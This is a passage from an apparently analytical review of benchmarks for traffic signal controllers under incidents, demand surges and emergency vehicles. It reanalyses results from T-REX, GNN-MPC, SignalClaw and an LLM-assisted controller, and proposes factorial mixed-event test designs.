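The ranking does change for the other learned controller. It beats fixed-time control by 9 seconds on the ordinary morning but loses by 45 seconds in the surge after an event. If the suite has only these two scenarios, fixed-time control scores better once the surge gets more than 9 / (9 + 45), or about 17%, of the weight. If the tester replaces the surge with the 50-metre blockage, the learned controller scores better at any weight.

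Removing the traffic from the east made the intersection easier to control. Travel time fell from 202 to 197 seconds under the learned phase-choosing controller and from 300 to 227 seconds under actuated control. The phase-choosing controller's advantage shrank because actuated control had less traffic to deal with, so we can't infer much from this scenario about how either would handle a real road closure.

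There is less evidence about surges in whole networks. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Transportation System Control* (Shi, 2021) reports that a controller in which neighbouring intersections share information was more robust to surges than the controllers it was compared with. The dispute over whether training on disruptions helps has mostly continued in studies of blockages.

### Training and testing on different incidents

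Nguyen and colleagues, including Rodrigues and Azevedo, returned to the question in 2025 with T-REX, their incident simulator. Their five networks were an artificial grid of 16 intersections, plus a corridor and a larger region in each of Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each incident run had two blockages at random places and times, so a controller trained on incidents was tested on new ones.

They trained three of the learned controllers from the RESCO tests, IDQN, MPLight and FMA2C, with and without incidents, then tested each version in both conditions without further training. In FMA2C, regional managers set goals for the controllers at individual intersections. (Nguyen and colleagues left out a fourth method, IPPO, because it overfitted during training.)

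The next table gives mean travel time in seconds over 100 test runs with incidents. "Without" and "with" refer to the training.

| Network | IDQN without | IDQN with | MPLight without | MPLight with | FMA2C without | FMA2C with | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 235 | 239 | 192 | 179 | 269 | 252 | 194 |
| Cologne corridor | 215 | 260 | 218 | 248 | 248 | 198 | 266 |
| Cologne region | 153 | 146 | 129 | 224 | 292 | 224 | 133 |
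| Ingolstadt corridor | 185 | 174 | 153 | 174 | 189 | 209 | 137 |
| Ingolstadt region | 285 | 453 | 515 | 556 | 366 | 334 | 597 |

Controllers trained without incidents had the shorter travel time in eight of the 15 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that controllers trained in ordinary traffic generalise better overall, but a split of eight to seven is weak support for that.

Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. For IDQN on the grid, the two means are 4 seconds apart, while the standard deviations across runs are 82 and 90 seconds. If the 100 runs are independent, eight of the 15 differences are more than twice their standard error. Training with incidents gave better results in five of those eight, and four of those five are for FMA2C. The largest difference was in the Ingolstadt region, where IDQN was 168 seconds faster when trained without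 incidents.

Even this calculation leaves out the variation between trained networks, because Nguyen and colleagues selected only one policy for each method and condition.

### What incident training costs in ordinary traffic

The result is clearer in tests without incidents, where training without incidents gave the shorter travel time in 10 of the 12 pairs from the four networks with usable figures. On the grid, IDQN's travel time was 152 seconds after ordinary training and 254 seconds after incident training, and the latter was 57% longer than MaxPressure's. Every incident training run included two blockages, so these controllers were never trained on a whole hour of normal traffic. Including incidents in only some training runs, perhaps one in five, might avoid much of this increase in travel time, but T-REX's experiments do not test such a mixture.

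The better training method therefore depends on how much weight incidents have in the score. On the grid, incident training made FMA2C 2 seconds slower in ordinary traffic and 17 seconds faster during incidents, so it is better if incident runs have more than about 11% of the weight. In the Cologne region, it made FMA2C 24 seconds slower in ordinary traffic and 68 seconds faster during incidents, which raises that threshold to 26%. For MPLight in the same region, incident training was worse in both conditions.

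### An index that hides the better controller

T-REX measures how well a controller generalises with a Performance Degradation Index:

PDI = (travel time in the test − travel time in training) / travel time in training

A value of 0.5 means that trips took 50% longer in the test than in training. On the grid, IDQN's index in incident tests was 0.61 after ordinary training and 0.07 after incident training, although travel times in the tests were nearly the same, at 235 and 239 seconds. The index was lower after incident training because trips already took 224 seconds during that training, compared with 146 seconds in ordinary training. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the index is poorly suited to comparing different training conditions, and they also report each method's travel time relative to MaxPressure.

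Percentage increases also make slow controllers look better, as in SignalClaw's blocked-lane test. The next table gives travel times on the grid from a separate experiment. The figures for learned controllers come from their best stretch of training in each condition.

| Controller | No incidents | Two incidents | Increase | Increase in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 s | 214 s | 10 s | 5% |
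| FMA2C | 216 s | 234 s | 18 s | 9% |
| Greedy | 145 s | 161 s | 15 s | 11% |
| MaxPressure | 160 s | 182 s | 22 s | 13% |
| MPLight | 160 s | 187 s | 27 s | 17% |
| IDQN | 146 s | 192 s | 46 s | 32% |

During incidents, IDQN was 22 seconds faster than fixed-time control, even though by percentage IDQN looks the least robust and fixed-time control the most. Greedy control had almost the same travel time as IDQN in ordinary traffic but was 31 seconds faster during incidents, which shows IDQN's weakness more clearly.

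Nguyen and colleagues describe FMA2C as the most robust of the learned methods in this experiment, based partly on the relative increase in the area under the learning curve, which adds up travel time over all of training. On the grid, FMA2C's increase was 11%, the smallest of the four learned methods. But its travel time during incidents was 20 seconds longer than with fixed-time control, so a city would gain nothing from this robustness. FMA2C had the smallest increase in only two of the five networks.

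Another T-REX measure, the Learning Stability Index, is the average squared change in travel time from one training episode to the next. IDQN's value on the grid rose from 7 to 815 when incidents were added. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the rise as unstable learning, but the incidents also differ between episodes. MaxPressure doesn't learn, yet its travel time in the grid's incident tests had a standard deviation of 19.7 seconds. For independent runs, the average squared change is twice the variance, or about 775. Most of IDQN's score could therefore come from the mix of mild and severe blockages, unless T-REX averages several training runs before calculating the index. Using the same sequence of incidents for every controller, and reporting the index for MaxPressure too, would show how much of the score comes from the incidents.

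The printed T-REX tables also contain two mistakes. The results for the Ingolstadt corridor list greedy control twice and omit IDQN. The order of the rows and matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest that the row labelled "Max-pressure" is greedy control, the first "Greedy" row is MaxPressure and the second is IDQN. For the Ingolstadt region, the detailed results for ordinary traffic repeat those of the corridor, so only four networks could be used for that comparison. The region's incident results agree with the published index and appear to be correct.

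### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that the experiments tested different skills. In 2019, the controllers trained on one disruption up to 80 times and were then tested on it again. With T-REX, they had to generalize from many different blockages to new ones.

IDQN and MPLight also had few incidents to learn from at each intersection. Each trained for 100 episodes with two incidents per episode, or 200 incidents in all. On the grid, IDQN has 16 separate neural networks, so if each incident mainly affected one intersection, each neural network would have had only about 12 incidents to learn from. FMA2C trained for 1,400 episodes, with 2,800 incidents. It is the only method that did better after incident training in most road networks (four of five), whereas IDQN did so in two and MPLight in one. FMA2C also has a different design, so the longer training may not be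 the reason. Training IDQN and MPLight on many more incidents would be a fair way to check.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They argue that a controller trained on a limited set of incidents may adapt to those particular locations and times, while one trained on ordinary traffic learns patterns that still hold during a moderate disruption.

The experimenters' way of selecting controllers may also have put incident training at a disadvantage. For each method, they chose the policy with the lowest average travel time over ten consecutive training episodes. In ordinary traffic on the grid, travel time barely changes between runs under a settled controller, so a low average usually means a good policy, but with random incidents it may only mean that the blockages in those ten episodes were mild.

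To estimate this effect roughly, suppose travel time varies between incident episodes with a standard deviation of 80 seconds, close to the figure for IDQN on the grid. An average of ten episodes then has a standard deviation of about 25 seconds. Among ten separate stretches of training with equally good policies, the best would look about 39 seconds better than it was. In the Cologne corridor, the IDQN policy selected from incident training had an average travel time of 135 seconds in its best ten episodes, but 260 seconds in new incident runs. Testers can avoid this problem by saving several policies during training, running them all on one fixed set of incidents, and keeping the best for a final test on another set.

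Continued training gave mixed results as well. Nguyen and colleagues trained the three controllers without incidents and then continued training with incidents, much as Rodrigues and Azevedo had done with the surge. On the grid, IDQN's travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds, then fell gradually but remained erratic. Travel times for MPLight and FMA2C rose less, by about 60 and 25 seconds, but then got worse as training went on. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C improved until it levelled off at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for greedy control, while IDQN did not adapt. Rodrigues and Azevedo's controller had recovered quickly in 2019, but again, it was trained on the same surge in every episode.

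Finally, none of these controllers receives data about events, so they may not be able to tell a queue behind a crash from one caused by heavy demand. Training on both kinds of queue could produce a compromise that suits neither. If that is the main problem, giving the controller data about the blockage should help more than extra training.

### A second comparison, with no clear winner

Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, trained five reinforcement learning controllers with and without incidents. The five were the four earlier methods and CoSLight, which also coordinates intersections. They tested both versions of each controller on the grid and on an Ingolstadt network with 21 intersections, in incident scenarios not used in training. The table shows which training gave the shorter mean travel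 time.

| Method | Grid | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|
| IDQN | Without incidents | With incidents |
| MPLight | With incidents | Without incidents |
| IPPO | Without incidents | With incidents |
| FMA2C | Without incidents | With incidents |
| CoSLight | Without incidents | With incidents |

Each kind of training was better in five of the ten cases. Incident training seems to help in Ingolstadt but not on the grid, except with MPLight, though the 2025 results don't fully support this. Two of the six combinations of method and network in both studies had the opposite result in 2025, when IDQN did far better in Ingolstadt without incident training and FMA2C did better on the grid with it.

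One reason may be that each entry again comes from a single trained model, so the winner in a particular cell could be luck. Repeating every training run five or ten times, with the same incidents for each pair, would show whether the pattern is real. Until then, it is safer to check which kind of training works better on each network than to assume that more exposure is better.

The 2026 study used the final test runs to choose between the two versions of each controller. This favours the reinforcement learning methods, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because a city would have to choose before knowing which incidents would occur.

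### One severe closure can decide the ranking

The grid results from 2026 also show how much depends on the severity of the incidents in a suite. There are five incident scenarios, E1 to E5, with two blockages in each. (They are unrelated to SignalClaw's ambulance scenarios of the same names.) E3 includes a complete road closure that lasts until the end of the run. Mean travel times in seconds were:

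| Controller | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 292 | 349 | 292 | 295 |
| MaxPressure | 162 | 163 | 282 | 163 | 170 |
| IDQN, trained without incidents | 152 | 220 | 573 | 149 | 156 |
| MPLight, trained with incidents | 161 | 162 | 233 | 161 | 166 |
| FMA2C, trained without incidents | 214 | 215 | 277 | 215 | 220 |

IDQN is the fastest of these controllers in E1, E4 and E5, and the slowest by far in E3. Compared with MPLight, it is an average of 10 seconds faster in the first three scenarios and 339 seconds slower in E3. If a suite contained only these four scenarios and weighted E1, E4 and E5 equally, MPLight would have the better weighted average once E3 got more than 10 / (10 + 339), or about 3%, of the weight. IDQN would rank first in a suite of short, partial blockages, but behind MPLight in a suite of 20 equally weighted scenarios that included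 a single long closure.

Incident training lengthened IDQN's mean travel time over the five scenarios, E3 included, so a lack of it may not explain why IDQN collapsed in E3. Separate results for each scenario would be more useful than the overall mean, because they would show whether the training helped in E3 and did harm elsewhere.

### Seeing the queue and knowing about the incident

The 2026 study mainly set out to test a different kind of learned controller, GNN-MPC. GNN-MPC learns to predict how queues will change instead of learning which phase to choose. Every ten seconds it compares sequences of phases over the next 20 to 60 seconds and applies the first step of the best one it finds. Graph neural networks make the predictions by passing information between connected intersections and between lanes that can have green together. The networks learned from simulations that included incidents,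 with MaxPressure controlling most of the signals.

GNN-MPC had shorter travel times than MaxPressure and all five reinforcement learning methods in every incident scenario. On the grid, its travel time was 139 to 143 seconds in the milder scenarios and 208 in E3. In Ingolstadt it averaged 233 seconds, compared with 308 for IDQN, the best reinforcement learning method, and 310 for MaxPressure. GNN-MPC was already 22 seconds faster than MaxPressure on the grid without incidents, so not all of its lead comes from handling them well. The incidents added 15 seconds to its travel time and 27 to MaxPressure's.

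Unlike the other controllers, GNN-MPC receives the location of each blockage and the number of lanes it closes as soon as the blockage starts. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld this data to test how much it matters, travel time on the grid rose by only 2 seconds, mostly in E3. There was no clear effect in Ingolstadt, although the result is compatible with a change of about 8 seconds in either direction. Frequent queue measurements seem to provide most of the information this controller needs.

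Measuring more of the queue made a much larger difference. Streets in Ingolstadt widen just before the intersection, so most lanes at the stop line are short, with a median length of 24 metres. Detectors tied to these lanes miss the cars waiting further back. Travel time with GNN-MPC was 73 seconds shorter when it also received a count of stopped cars up to 300 metres from the intersection. The same kind of count cut travel time with MaxPressure by 41 seconds.

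These findings suggest that a lack of incident data doesn't fully explain the poor results of incident training. An event-blind controller in Ingolstadt may do badly during a blockage because it can't measure the resulting queue, which more training wouldn't fix. But GNN-MPC calculates a new plan every ten seconds, while a DQN has only its trained responses to rely on, so a DQN might benefit more from being told about the incident. The study doesn't test a reinforcement learning controller that receives incident data.

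Controllers that miss these queues can also keep vehicles from entering the network. In Ingolstadt, MaxPressure without the extra count left an average of 193 of 4,240 vehicles waiting outside the network for the whole run, compared with 12 for GNN-MPC. The travel times above include these vehicles, measured from their scheduled departure.

GNN-MPC is also slow. On a consumer graphics card, one decision took an average of 10 to 11 seconds on the grid, about as long as the interval between decisions. In the simulation, each plan is available immediately. A version with a shorter planning horizon was about four times faster in Ingolstadt with no measurable loss in performance, so this problem may be solvable.

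### Describing the incident in words

Wei and colleagues give a controller incident data without any training on disruptions. In their system, Virtual Traffic Police, a language model reads a short description of the incident and adjusts the settings of an ordinary controller. That controller is either MaxPressure or model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a traffic model written by engineers.

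MaxPressure's settings are weights that represent how many vehicles each lane can discharge. Suppose 30 cars are stuck behind a crash on one approach, and 14 cars wait on the cross street. With equal weights and empty streets ahead, MaxPressure gives green to the blocked approach, where nobody can move. Setting the blocked lanes' weight to zero fixes this, but a cautious weight of 0.5 is still too high, because 30 × 0.5 = 15 is more than 14. In one example, the language model working alone set the weight of a fully blocked lane to 0.5, but when given notes on similar incidents, it correctly set the weight to zero.

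The notes come from a small library that starts with three entries on accidents and three on roadworks. After each decision during use, a second call to the language model checks the reasoning and adds the case and its verdict to the library as readable text.

Wei and colleagues tested it in one-hour simulations of a single intersection. The next table gives average delay in seconds for the two blockages, without and with the language model and its library.

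| Blockage and demand | MaxPressure alone | MaxPressure with language model | MPC alone | MPC with language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident closes an approach, high | 305.5 | 232.3 | 215.9 | 185.3 |
| Accident closes an approach, moderate | 213.4 | 177.9 | 197.6 | 166.2 |
| Roadworks close some lanes, high | 140.2 | 134.7 | 135.9 | 121.6 |
| Roadworks close some lanes, moderate | 28.5 | 25.9 | 54.8 | 49.5 |

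The system cut delay by 14% to 24% for the accident and by 4% to 11% for the roadworks. Changing the underlying controller sometimes affected delay more. In the accident with high demand, MPC alone had less delay than MaxPressure with the language model. For roadworks with moderate demand, MaxPressure alone had about half the delay of MPC with the language model. At moderate demand, MaxPressure alone would score better than MPC alone on a suite with just these two blockages, unless the accident had more than 62% of the weight.

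The remaining two cases had no entries in the library at first. In one, ten ambulances cross the intersection during the hour. In the other, elderly pedestrians walk at 0.7 metres per second, so they cover only 21 metres during the minimum green of 30 seconds. Here are the results at high demand, with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model:

| Case and controller | Alone | First encounter | Second encounter |
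|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance delay, MaxPressure | 97.6 s | 5.2 s | 0 s |
| Ambulance delay, MPC | 50.4 s | 4.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Elderly people who finish crossing, MaxPressure | 30% | 84% | 99% |
| Elderly people who finish crossing, MPC | 19% | 40% | 83% |

With GPT-4o, ambulances under MaxPressure still waited 71 seconds in the first encounter, but only 6.3 seconds in the second. The second encounter repeats the same incident, so the improvement resembles the rehearsal in the 2019 study more than success on a new incident. The language models also made some outcomes worse when they had neither the library nor step-by-step instructions. With DeepSeek-V3 adjusting MaxPressure, for example, the share of elderly people who finished crossing fell from 30% to 4%.

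Wei and colleagues assume that a correct description of the incident is always available, and they report no variation between simulation runs. They also don't test a simple rule for blockages that sets the weight of a blocked lane to zero. With the library, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o produced identical delays, to a hundredth of a second, in all eight blockage tests, presumably because they chose the same settings. For a fully blocked lane, one line of code would probably do the same. The language model would be more useful for incidents that nobody has written a rule for, such as the slow pedestrians, but its first attempts at these varied a great deal.

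## What mixed-event tests reveal

Almost all the experiments described so far inject one kind of event at a time. On a real street, an ambulance can arrive while a lane is blocked, and the combination can be worse than one would expect from the separate tests. Suppose an intersection has 10% of its green time to spare. Early greens for ambulances use 6%, and a blocked lane uses 7%. The signal can handle either event alone, but together they need 13%, so a queue grows until one of them ends.

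Lei and colleagues tested SignalClaw on one such combination. In their blockage scenario, I1, a vehicle breaks down on a main east–west street 600 seconds into the one-hour run and blocks one lane for 300 seconds. Their mixed scenario, M1, has a breakdown at the same time and an ambulance every 300 seconds, as in E1. The table gives mean delays in seconds over five seeds.

| Controller | I1, average delay | M1, average delay | M1, emergency delay |
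|---|---|---|---|
| PI-Light | 11.5 | 12.1 | 62.4 |
| DQN | 12.8 | 13.5 | 82.7 |
| SignalClaw | 10.8 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| MaxPressure | 16.2 | 16.8 | 55.3 |
| Fixed-time | 53.2 | 54.1 | 352.5 |

SignalClaw has the lowest average delay on I1 but not on M1, where PI-Light's is 1.1 seconds lower. Ambulances on M1 wait far less under SignalClaw than under any other controller.

### A small lead in the blockage test

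SignalClaw's lead over PI-Light on I1 is 0.7 seconds. Lei and colleagues report a p-value of 0.048 using Welch's test, which does not assume that both controllers vary equally between runs. If the two controllers were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time.

The printed means and standard deviations don't reproduce that result. Both controllers have a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds over five seeds, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.81/5 + 0.81/5) = 0.57 seconds. The lead is 1.23 times that, which gives a recalculated p-value of about 0.25. The same calculation for SignalClaw's lead over the DQN gives about 0.15, while the paper reports 0.015. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. On these figures, I1 doesn't show that SignalClaw handles a blockage better than PI-Light.

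SignalClaw also had an advantage in this test because the search for its blockage rule ran on I1 itself, while PI-Light and the DQN were developed on routine traffic. Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 experiment involved the same kind of rehearsal.

The blockage rule also had little time to make a difference. The detector waits 120 seconds, so the rule could run for at most 180 seconds, or 5% of the hour, and only near the blocked street. If 3,000 vehicles used the network, a lead of 0.7 seconds per vehicle amounts to 2,100 vehicle-seconds. To produce all of that, the rule would have had to reduce the number of waiting vehicles by about 12 throughout those three minutes. That is possible if the queue would otherwise have spread to other intersections. But some of the lead could come from SignalClaw's hand-written congestion rule, which takes over when a queue is longer than it was for 90% of the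 previous five minutes. Rerunning I1 without the blockage rule would show how much that rule contributed.

The printed rule has a weakness that a longer blockage might expose. During an incident, each lane scores five points for every moving vehicle and none for waiting ones, minus half a point for each vehicle on the street ahead. Twelve cars stuck behind a breakdown therefore score zero, which avoids giving them a useless green. But ten cars waiting at an ordinary red light also score zero, so a phase with a single approaching car outscores them. They could wait a long time on a quiet side street, where new cars seldom arrive.

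### The result with both events

SignalClaw's average delay was 1.7 seconds longer than PI-Light's on E1, which has ambulances but no blockage. Adding the differences from the single-event scenarios predicts a gap of about 0.8 seconds on M1, close to the actual 1.1. The change in ranking between I1 and M1 therefore does not mean that the two events interfere with each other under SignalClaw.

Whether that gap matters depends on the weight given to ambulances. The break-even formula puts SignalClaw ahead of PI-Light on M1 when emergency delay has more than 1.1 / (1.1 + 43.9) = 2.4% of the weight. However, Lei and colleagues ran simple preemption only on E1 and E2, where it had the shortest ambulance waits, so the M1 results don't show whether SignalClaw's rules handle the combination better than an immediate green does.

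Mean emergency delay rose from E1 to M1 by 3.8 seconds under SignalClaw and 13.0 seconds under MaxPressure. Each mean covers about 12 ambulances, most of which travelled when no lane was blocked. If two ambulances accounted for the whole increase, each would have waited 23 seconds longer under SignalClaw and 78 seconds longer under MaxPressure. SignalClaw's increase is only about twice its standard error, so it may be partly noise. A list of each ambulance's wait and entry time would be more useful than the mean.

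### How little the events overlap

Lei and colleagues give no duration for the blockage in M1. If it lasts 300 seconds, as in I1, the lane is closed for about 8% of the hour. If the ambulances also enter at exact multiples of 300 seconds, one enters just as the lane closes and another just as it reopens, when some of the queue may remain. The blockage would then affect one or two of the 12 ambulances, and the other ten or so would face conditions much like those in E1.

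Those one or two ambulances also have to be in the right place. The streets between the 16 intersections form 48 one-way links, so a random route that uses four of them has a one-in-twelve chance of including the blocked one. Five runs would put five to ten ambulances in the network at about the right time, and the expected number on the blocked link is less than one. An ambulance could still meet the queue on a neighbouring street, but perhaps none of them had to get past the broken-down vehicle.

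The detector's 120-second wait reduces the overlap further. SignalClaw's ambulance and blockage rules compete only if an ambulance is within 200 metres of an intersection where the detector is reporting a breakdown. On the timetable above, the detector reports the breakdown at about second 720. An ambulance that entered at second 600 could have driven 2.4 kilometres by then if it never stopped, so it may already have left.

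M1 is therefore mainly evidence that SignalClaw can handle an ambulance and a blockage separately in the same hour, and only weak evidence that the fixed order of precedence works well when both need attention at the same time. Counting the seconds when two event rules competed at one intersection would show how much M1 tested that order.

### Measuring the interaction

Four scenarios are enough to estimate whether two events are worse together than separately:

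interaction = mixed − emergency − blockage + routine

Suppose average delay is 10 seconds in routine traffic, 12 with ambulances and 13 with a blockage. If the effects add up, delay with both events is 15 seconds and the interaction is zero. If delay with both is 18 seconds, the interaction is 18 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 3 seconds. A negative interaction means the two events together add less delay than the sum of their separate effects.

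With T1, the first of the six routine scenarios, as the routine case, SignalClaw's interaction is 13.2 − 11.5 − 10.8 + 8.7 = −0.4 seconds. The paper does not calculate this measure, so the values below are derived from its printed means and standard deviations. The standard errors assume independent runs.

| Controller | Interaction in average delay | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PI-Light | −0.7 s | 0.8 s |
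| DQN | −2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| SignalClaw | −0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| MaxPressure | +0.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Fixed-time | −0.3 s | 1.7 s |

None of the five interactions is clearly different from zero. The DQN's −2.7 seconds probably reflects the choice of T1 as the baseline more than any benefit from having both events. The DQN's average delay was 7.9 seconds on T1 and 11.3 on E1, and 12 slow ambulance trips among 3,000 vehicles would explain only about 0.3 seconds of the difference. The traffic on E1 may therefore have differed from that on T1 in some way the DQN handled badly, such as the mix of routes. If the DQN's true routine delay in the event scenarios was 11.0 seconds, its interaction would be +0.4 instead of −2.7. The measure is reliable only if demand, routes and seeds are the same in all four scenarios.

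Averaging over the whole hour also hides much of the interaction. If two events make every vehicle wait 10 seconds longer than expected, but only during the five minutes when they overlap, the hourly average rises by just 0.8 seconds. With SignalClaw's standard error, the extra delay would have to reach about 16 seconds per vehicle during the overlap to be distinguishable from noise. A tester can avoid this by comparing only the vehicles that travel between the start of the blockage and the end of the recovery, using the same window in all four scenarios.

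Lei and colleagues present M1 as confirmation that separately developed rules work together without joint training. However, they acknowledge in their list of limitations that only one mixed scenario supports this claim. They suggest adding other combinations, including ambulances with buses and three events at once, and varying arrival patterns, severity and the order of precedence.

### Near relatives of a mixed test

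Some other studies cover several kinds of event but don't combine them. Wei and colleagues test crashes, roadworks, ambulances and slow pedestrians separately. Their system would also need another rule to handle some combinations, because its checking step requires a lane's assumed capacity to fall when something obstructs the lane and rise when the lane gets priority. These requirements conflict when an ambulance is approaching in a partly blocked lane.

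In T-REX, Nguyen and colleagues' incident simulator, the two blockages in a run can overlap. If the blockage durations are in minutes, they overlap in about 70% of runs. But because both events are blockages, the controller never has to choose between, for example, clearing a queue and letting an ambulance through.

*Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests controllers for truck traffic rather than signals. It injects an accident, bad weather, a failed charging station or a surge in demand 30% of the way through a run, and reports the results for each event separately. The controllers' ranking depends on the event. An accident raised travel time by 13% under the baseline controller and 155% under the "assisted" one, while a surge raised it by 43% and 39% respectively. These single-event results don't show which controller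 would cope better with an accident during a surge.

Research on conventional signals has paid more attention to conflicts between vehicles that request a green at the same time. In *A Framework and Analytical Methods for Evaluation of Preferential Treatment*, a dissertation on emergency preemption and bus priority at the same intersections, Louisell points out that researchers had developed separate ways to evaluate the two. Guin, Roy and colleagues (2023) still treat emergency vehicles and buses as separate tasks in *Strategy Analysis and Evaluation for Emergency Vehicle Preemption and Transit Signal Priority*, a project for the Georgia transport department.

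Saleem, Das and colleagues (2021) use an optimisation model to schedule greens jointly for several emergency vehicles requesting priority and for trucks in the "dilemma zone", where a driver is too close to stop comfortably but too far to clear the intersection before red. Immediate preemption could turn the light red just as a heavy truck reaches that zone, and delay figures don't measure this risk.

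When buses make conflicting priority requests, their delay depends heavily on the rule for choosing between them. Hu, Park and Lee's *Transit signal priority accommodating conflicting requests under Connected Vehicles technology* (2016) compared a method designed for conflicting requests with conventional bus priority at a simulated intersection in Charlottesville, Virginia. The new method cut average bus delay by between 5% and 48% across four levels of congestion. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the same research, *Transit Signal Priority (TSP) logic that resolves conflicting TSP requests* (2017), gives a maximum reduction of 57% compared with first-come, first-served priority. The benefit varies too much for results at one traffic level to represent the others.

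### All eight combinations of three events

A fuller suite would switch ambulances, a surge and a blockage on and off independently, which gives eight combinations. Statisticians call this a factorial design. SignalClaw's published scenarios cover only half of it:

| Ambulances | Surge | Blockage | SignalClaw scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | T1 |
| Yes | No | No | E1, E2 |
| No | Yes | No | None (B1 and B2 have regular bus timetables) |
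| No | No | Yes | I1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | M1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Combining a surge with a blockage may be the most informative test of event-blind controllers. If traffic surges from the west while a vehicle is broken down in the north, a controller that counts waiting vehicles could give green to the wrong street.

A factorial design also makes good use of computing time. With 20 seeds for each of the eight combinations, a controller needs 160 runs. To measure the average effect of ambulances, the tester compares the 80 runs that include them with the 80 that don't. If the tester instead divided the 160 runs equally among routine traffic and the three single-event scenarios, the same comparison would have only 40 runs on each side, and the tester couldn't measure how the events interact.

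Mixed-event tests take a manageable amount of time to run. Lei and colleagues report that 175 evaluation runs took about 10 hours on one desktop machine. At that rate, testing five controllers with 160 runs each would take about 46 hours.

With eight combinations, the tester can also estimate a three-way interaction, which measures whether the interaction between two events changes when the third is present. It equals the delay with all three events, minus the delays for the three pairs, plus the delays for the three single events, minus the routine delay. Each of these eight averages adds noise. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, 20 seeds give a standard error of about 0.44 seconds, twice that of a two-way interaction averaged over runs with and without the third event. A small three-way interaction would therefore be hard to detect, but one large enough to cause long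 queues should be detectable.

### Controlling when and where events meet

Switching two events on in the same hour doesn't ensure that they meet, as M1 shows. The tester can instead fix the blockage and vary when the ambulance reaches the intersection next to it. For a 300-second blockage and SignalClaw's detector, useful arrival times would be:

- 60 seconds before the lane closes, as a baseline
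- 60 seconds after it closes, before the detector reports it
- 200 seconds after it closes, when both rules should be active
- 30 seconds after it reopens, when a queue may remain

The same suite should include runs where the ambulance and the blockage are far enough apart in time for the signal to recover from preemption. Both kinds of run then contain the same events, so any difference between them comes from the overlap.

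Guin and colleagues used this kind of control only for emergency vehicles. In a simulation of Peachtree Industrial Boulevard, a busy road near Atlanta, they varied when an emergency vehicle entered and examined how its travel time changed. In another experiment, one emergency vehicle followed another at a gap that varied between runs. The gap matters because a signal may return to its normal sequence after the first vehicle and then have to interrupt it again for the second.

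Ambulances on crossing streets are harder still, since they can't both have a green. SignalClaw's inputs include only the distance to the nearest emergency vehicle and the phase it needs. Suppose one ambulance is stuck in a queue 60 metres from the stop line and has just received a green. Another appears 200 metres away on the cross street, travelling at 20 metres per second. About seven seconds later, the second ambulance is nearer, so the rule switches to its phase, although the queue ahead of the first has barely started to move. In E2, ambulances enter at two-minute intervals on random routes, so such conflicts should be uncommon.

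Asaduzzaman (2017) criticises conventional preemption for having no way to rank conflicting requests, and proposes a control algorithm that ranks them while limiting the delay to other traffic. A learned controller also needs to be tested on conflicting requests from two ambulances, with each ambulance's delay reported separately.

The ambulance's destination matters too, because ambulances often drive to crashes and so meet blocked lanes more often than independent random timing would suggest. In M1, the routes are unrelated to the breakdown. Sending the ambulance to the blocked street and then away from it would test a more realistic combination and guarantee that it meets the queue.

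### Changing the order of precedence

SignalClaw ranks events in a fixed order. When events overlap, it runs only the rule for the highest-ranked one until that event ends. Engineers can easily predict which rule will run, but the outcome can still be poor.

Suppose a crash closes a whole street and an ambulance is stuck behind it, 150 metres from the stop line. SignalClaw's ambulance rule would give the ambulance's phase 10 × (200 − 150) = 500 points per lane. Each waiting car on the cross street scores 2 points, so that street would need about 250 cars in each lane to match the ambulance's score. Unless a maximum green time ends the phase, the signal could stay green for the blocked street, where nobody can move, until the crash is cleared. The blockage rule might have given the time to the cross street, but it would not run because it ranks below the ambulance rule.

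A tester can check whether the events in a scenario conflict by running them three ways: with the ambulance first, with the blockage first, and with a blockage rule that can override a green that moves no vehicles. If the order doesn't change any delay, the scenario probably contains no real conflict.

Some parts of the priority order are fixed. *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, from a Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) manual, allows several kinds of preemption at one signal but requires each to have a priority, and trains always override emergency vehicles. Training slides in ITE's *Preemption and Priority* (2022) describe a controller with ten ranked inputs. The top six are for trains and emergency vehicles, and the lower four can serve buses. Chen and colleagues note, however, that US agencies disagree about whether preemption for trains should come before pedestrians.

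Instead of following a fixed order, a controller can compare requests by importance. *Optimization Model for Transit Signal Priority Under Conflicting Priority Requests* gives priority to the bus with the largest weighted delay, where the weight depends on factors such as the type of route. A crowded, late bus can then receive priority over one that arrived slightly earlier.

*SIGMA* (2026) uses weights in a reinforcement learning controller to balance emergency response against limiting queues, waiting times and frequent phase changes. A language model turns written instructions into priorities for the controller. Changing the weights changed the trade-off between these aims, and removing the emergency part made the controller much slower to respond to emergency vehicles. Testers should run controllers like this with several sets of weights in each scenario. Otherwise, a poor result may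 only mean that the chosen weights don't match those in the test score.

### Searching for bad cases automatically

Even a factorial suite covers only a few of the ways events can coincide. On SignalClaw's grid, a tester could place a blockage on any of 48 links, start it in any of 60 minutes and give it one of five durations. An ambulance could have any of 240 pairs of start and end points and enter in any of 60 minutes. Together these choices make 207 million combinations, which would take more than a thousand years to run at the speed of Lei and colleagues' evaluation.

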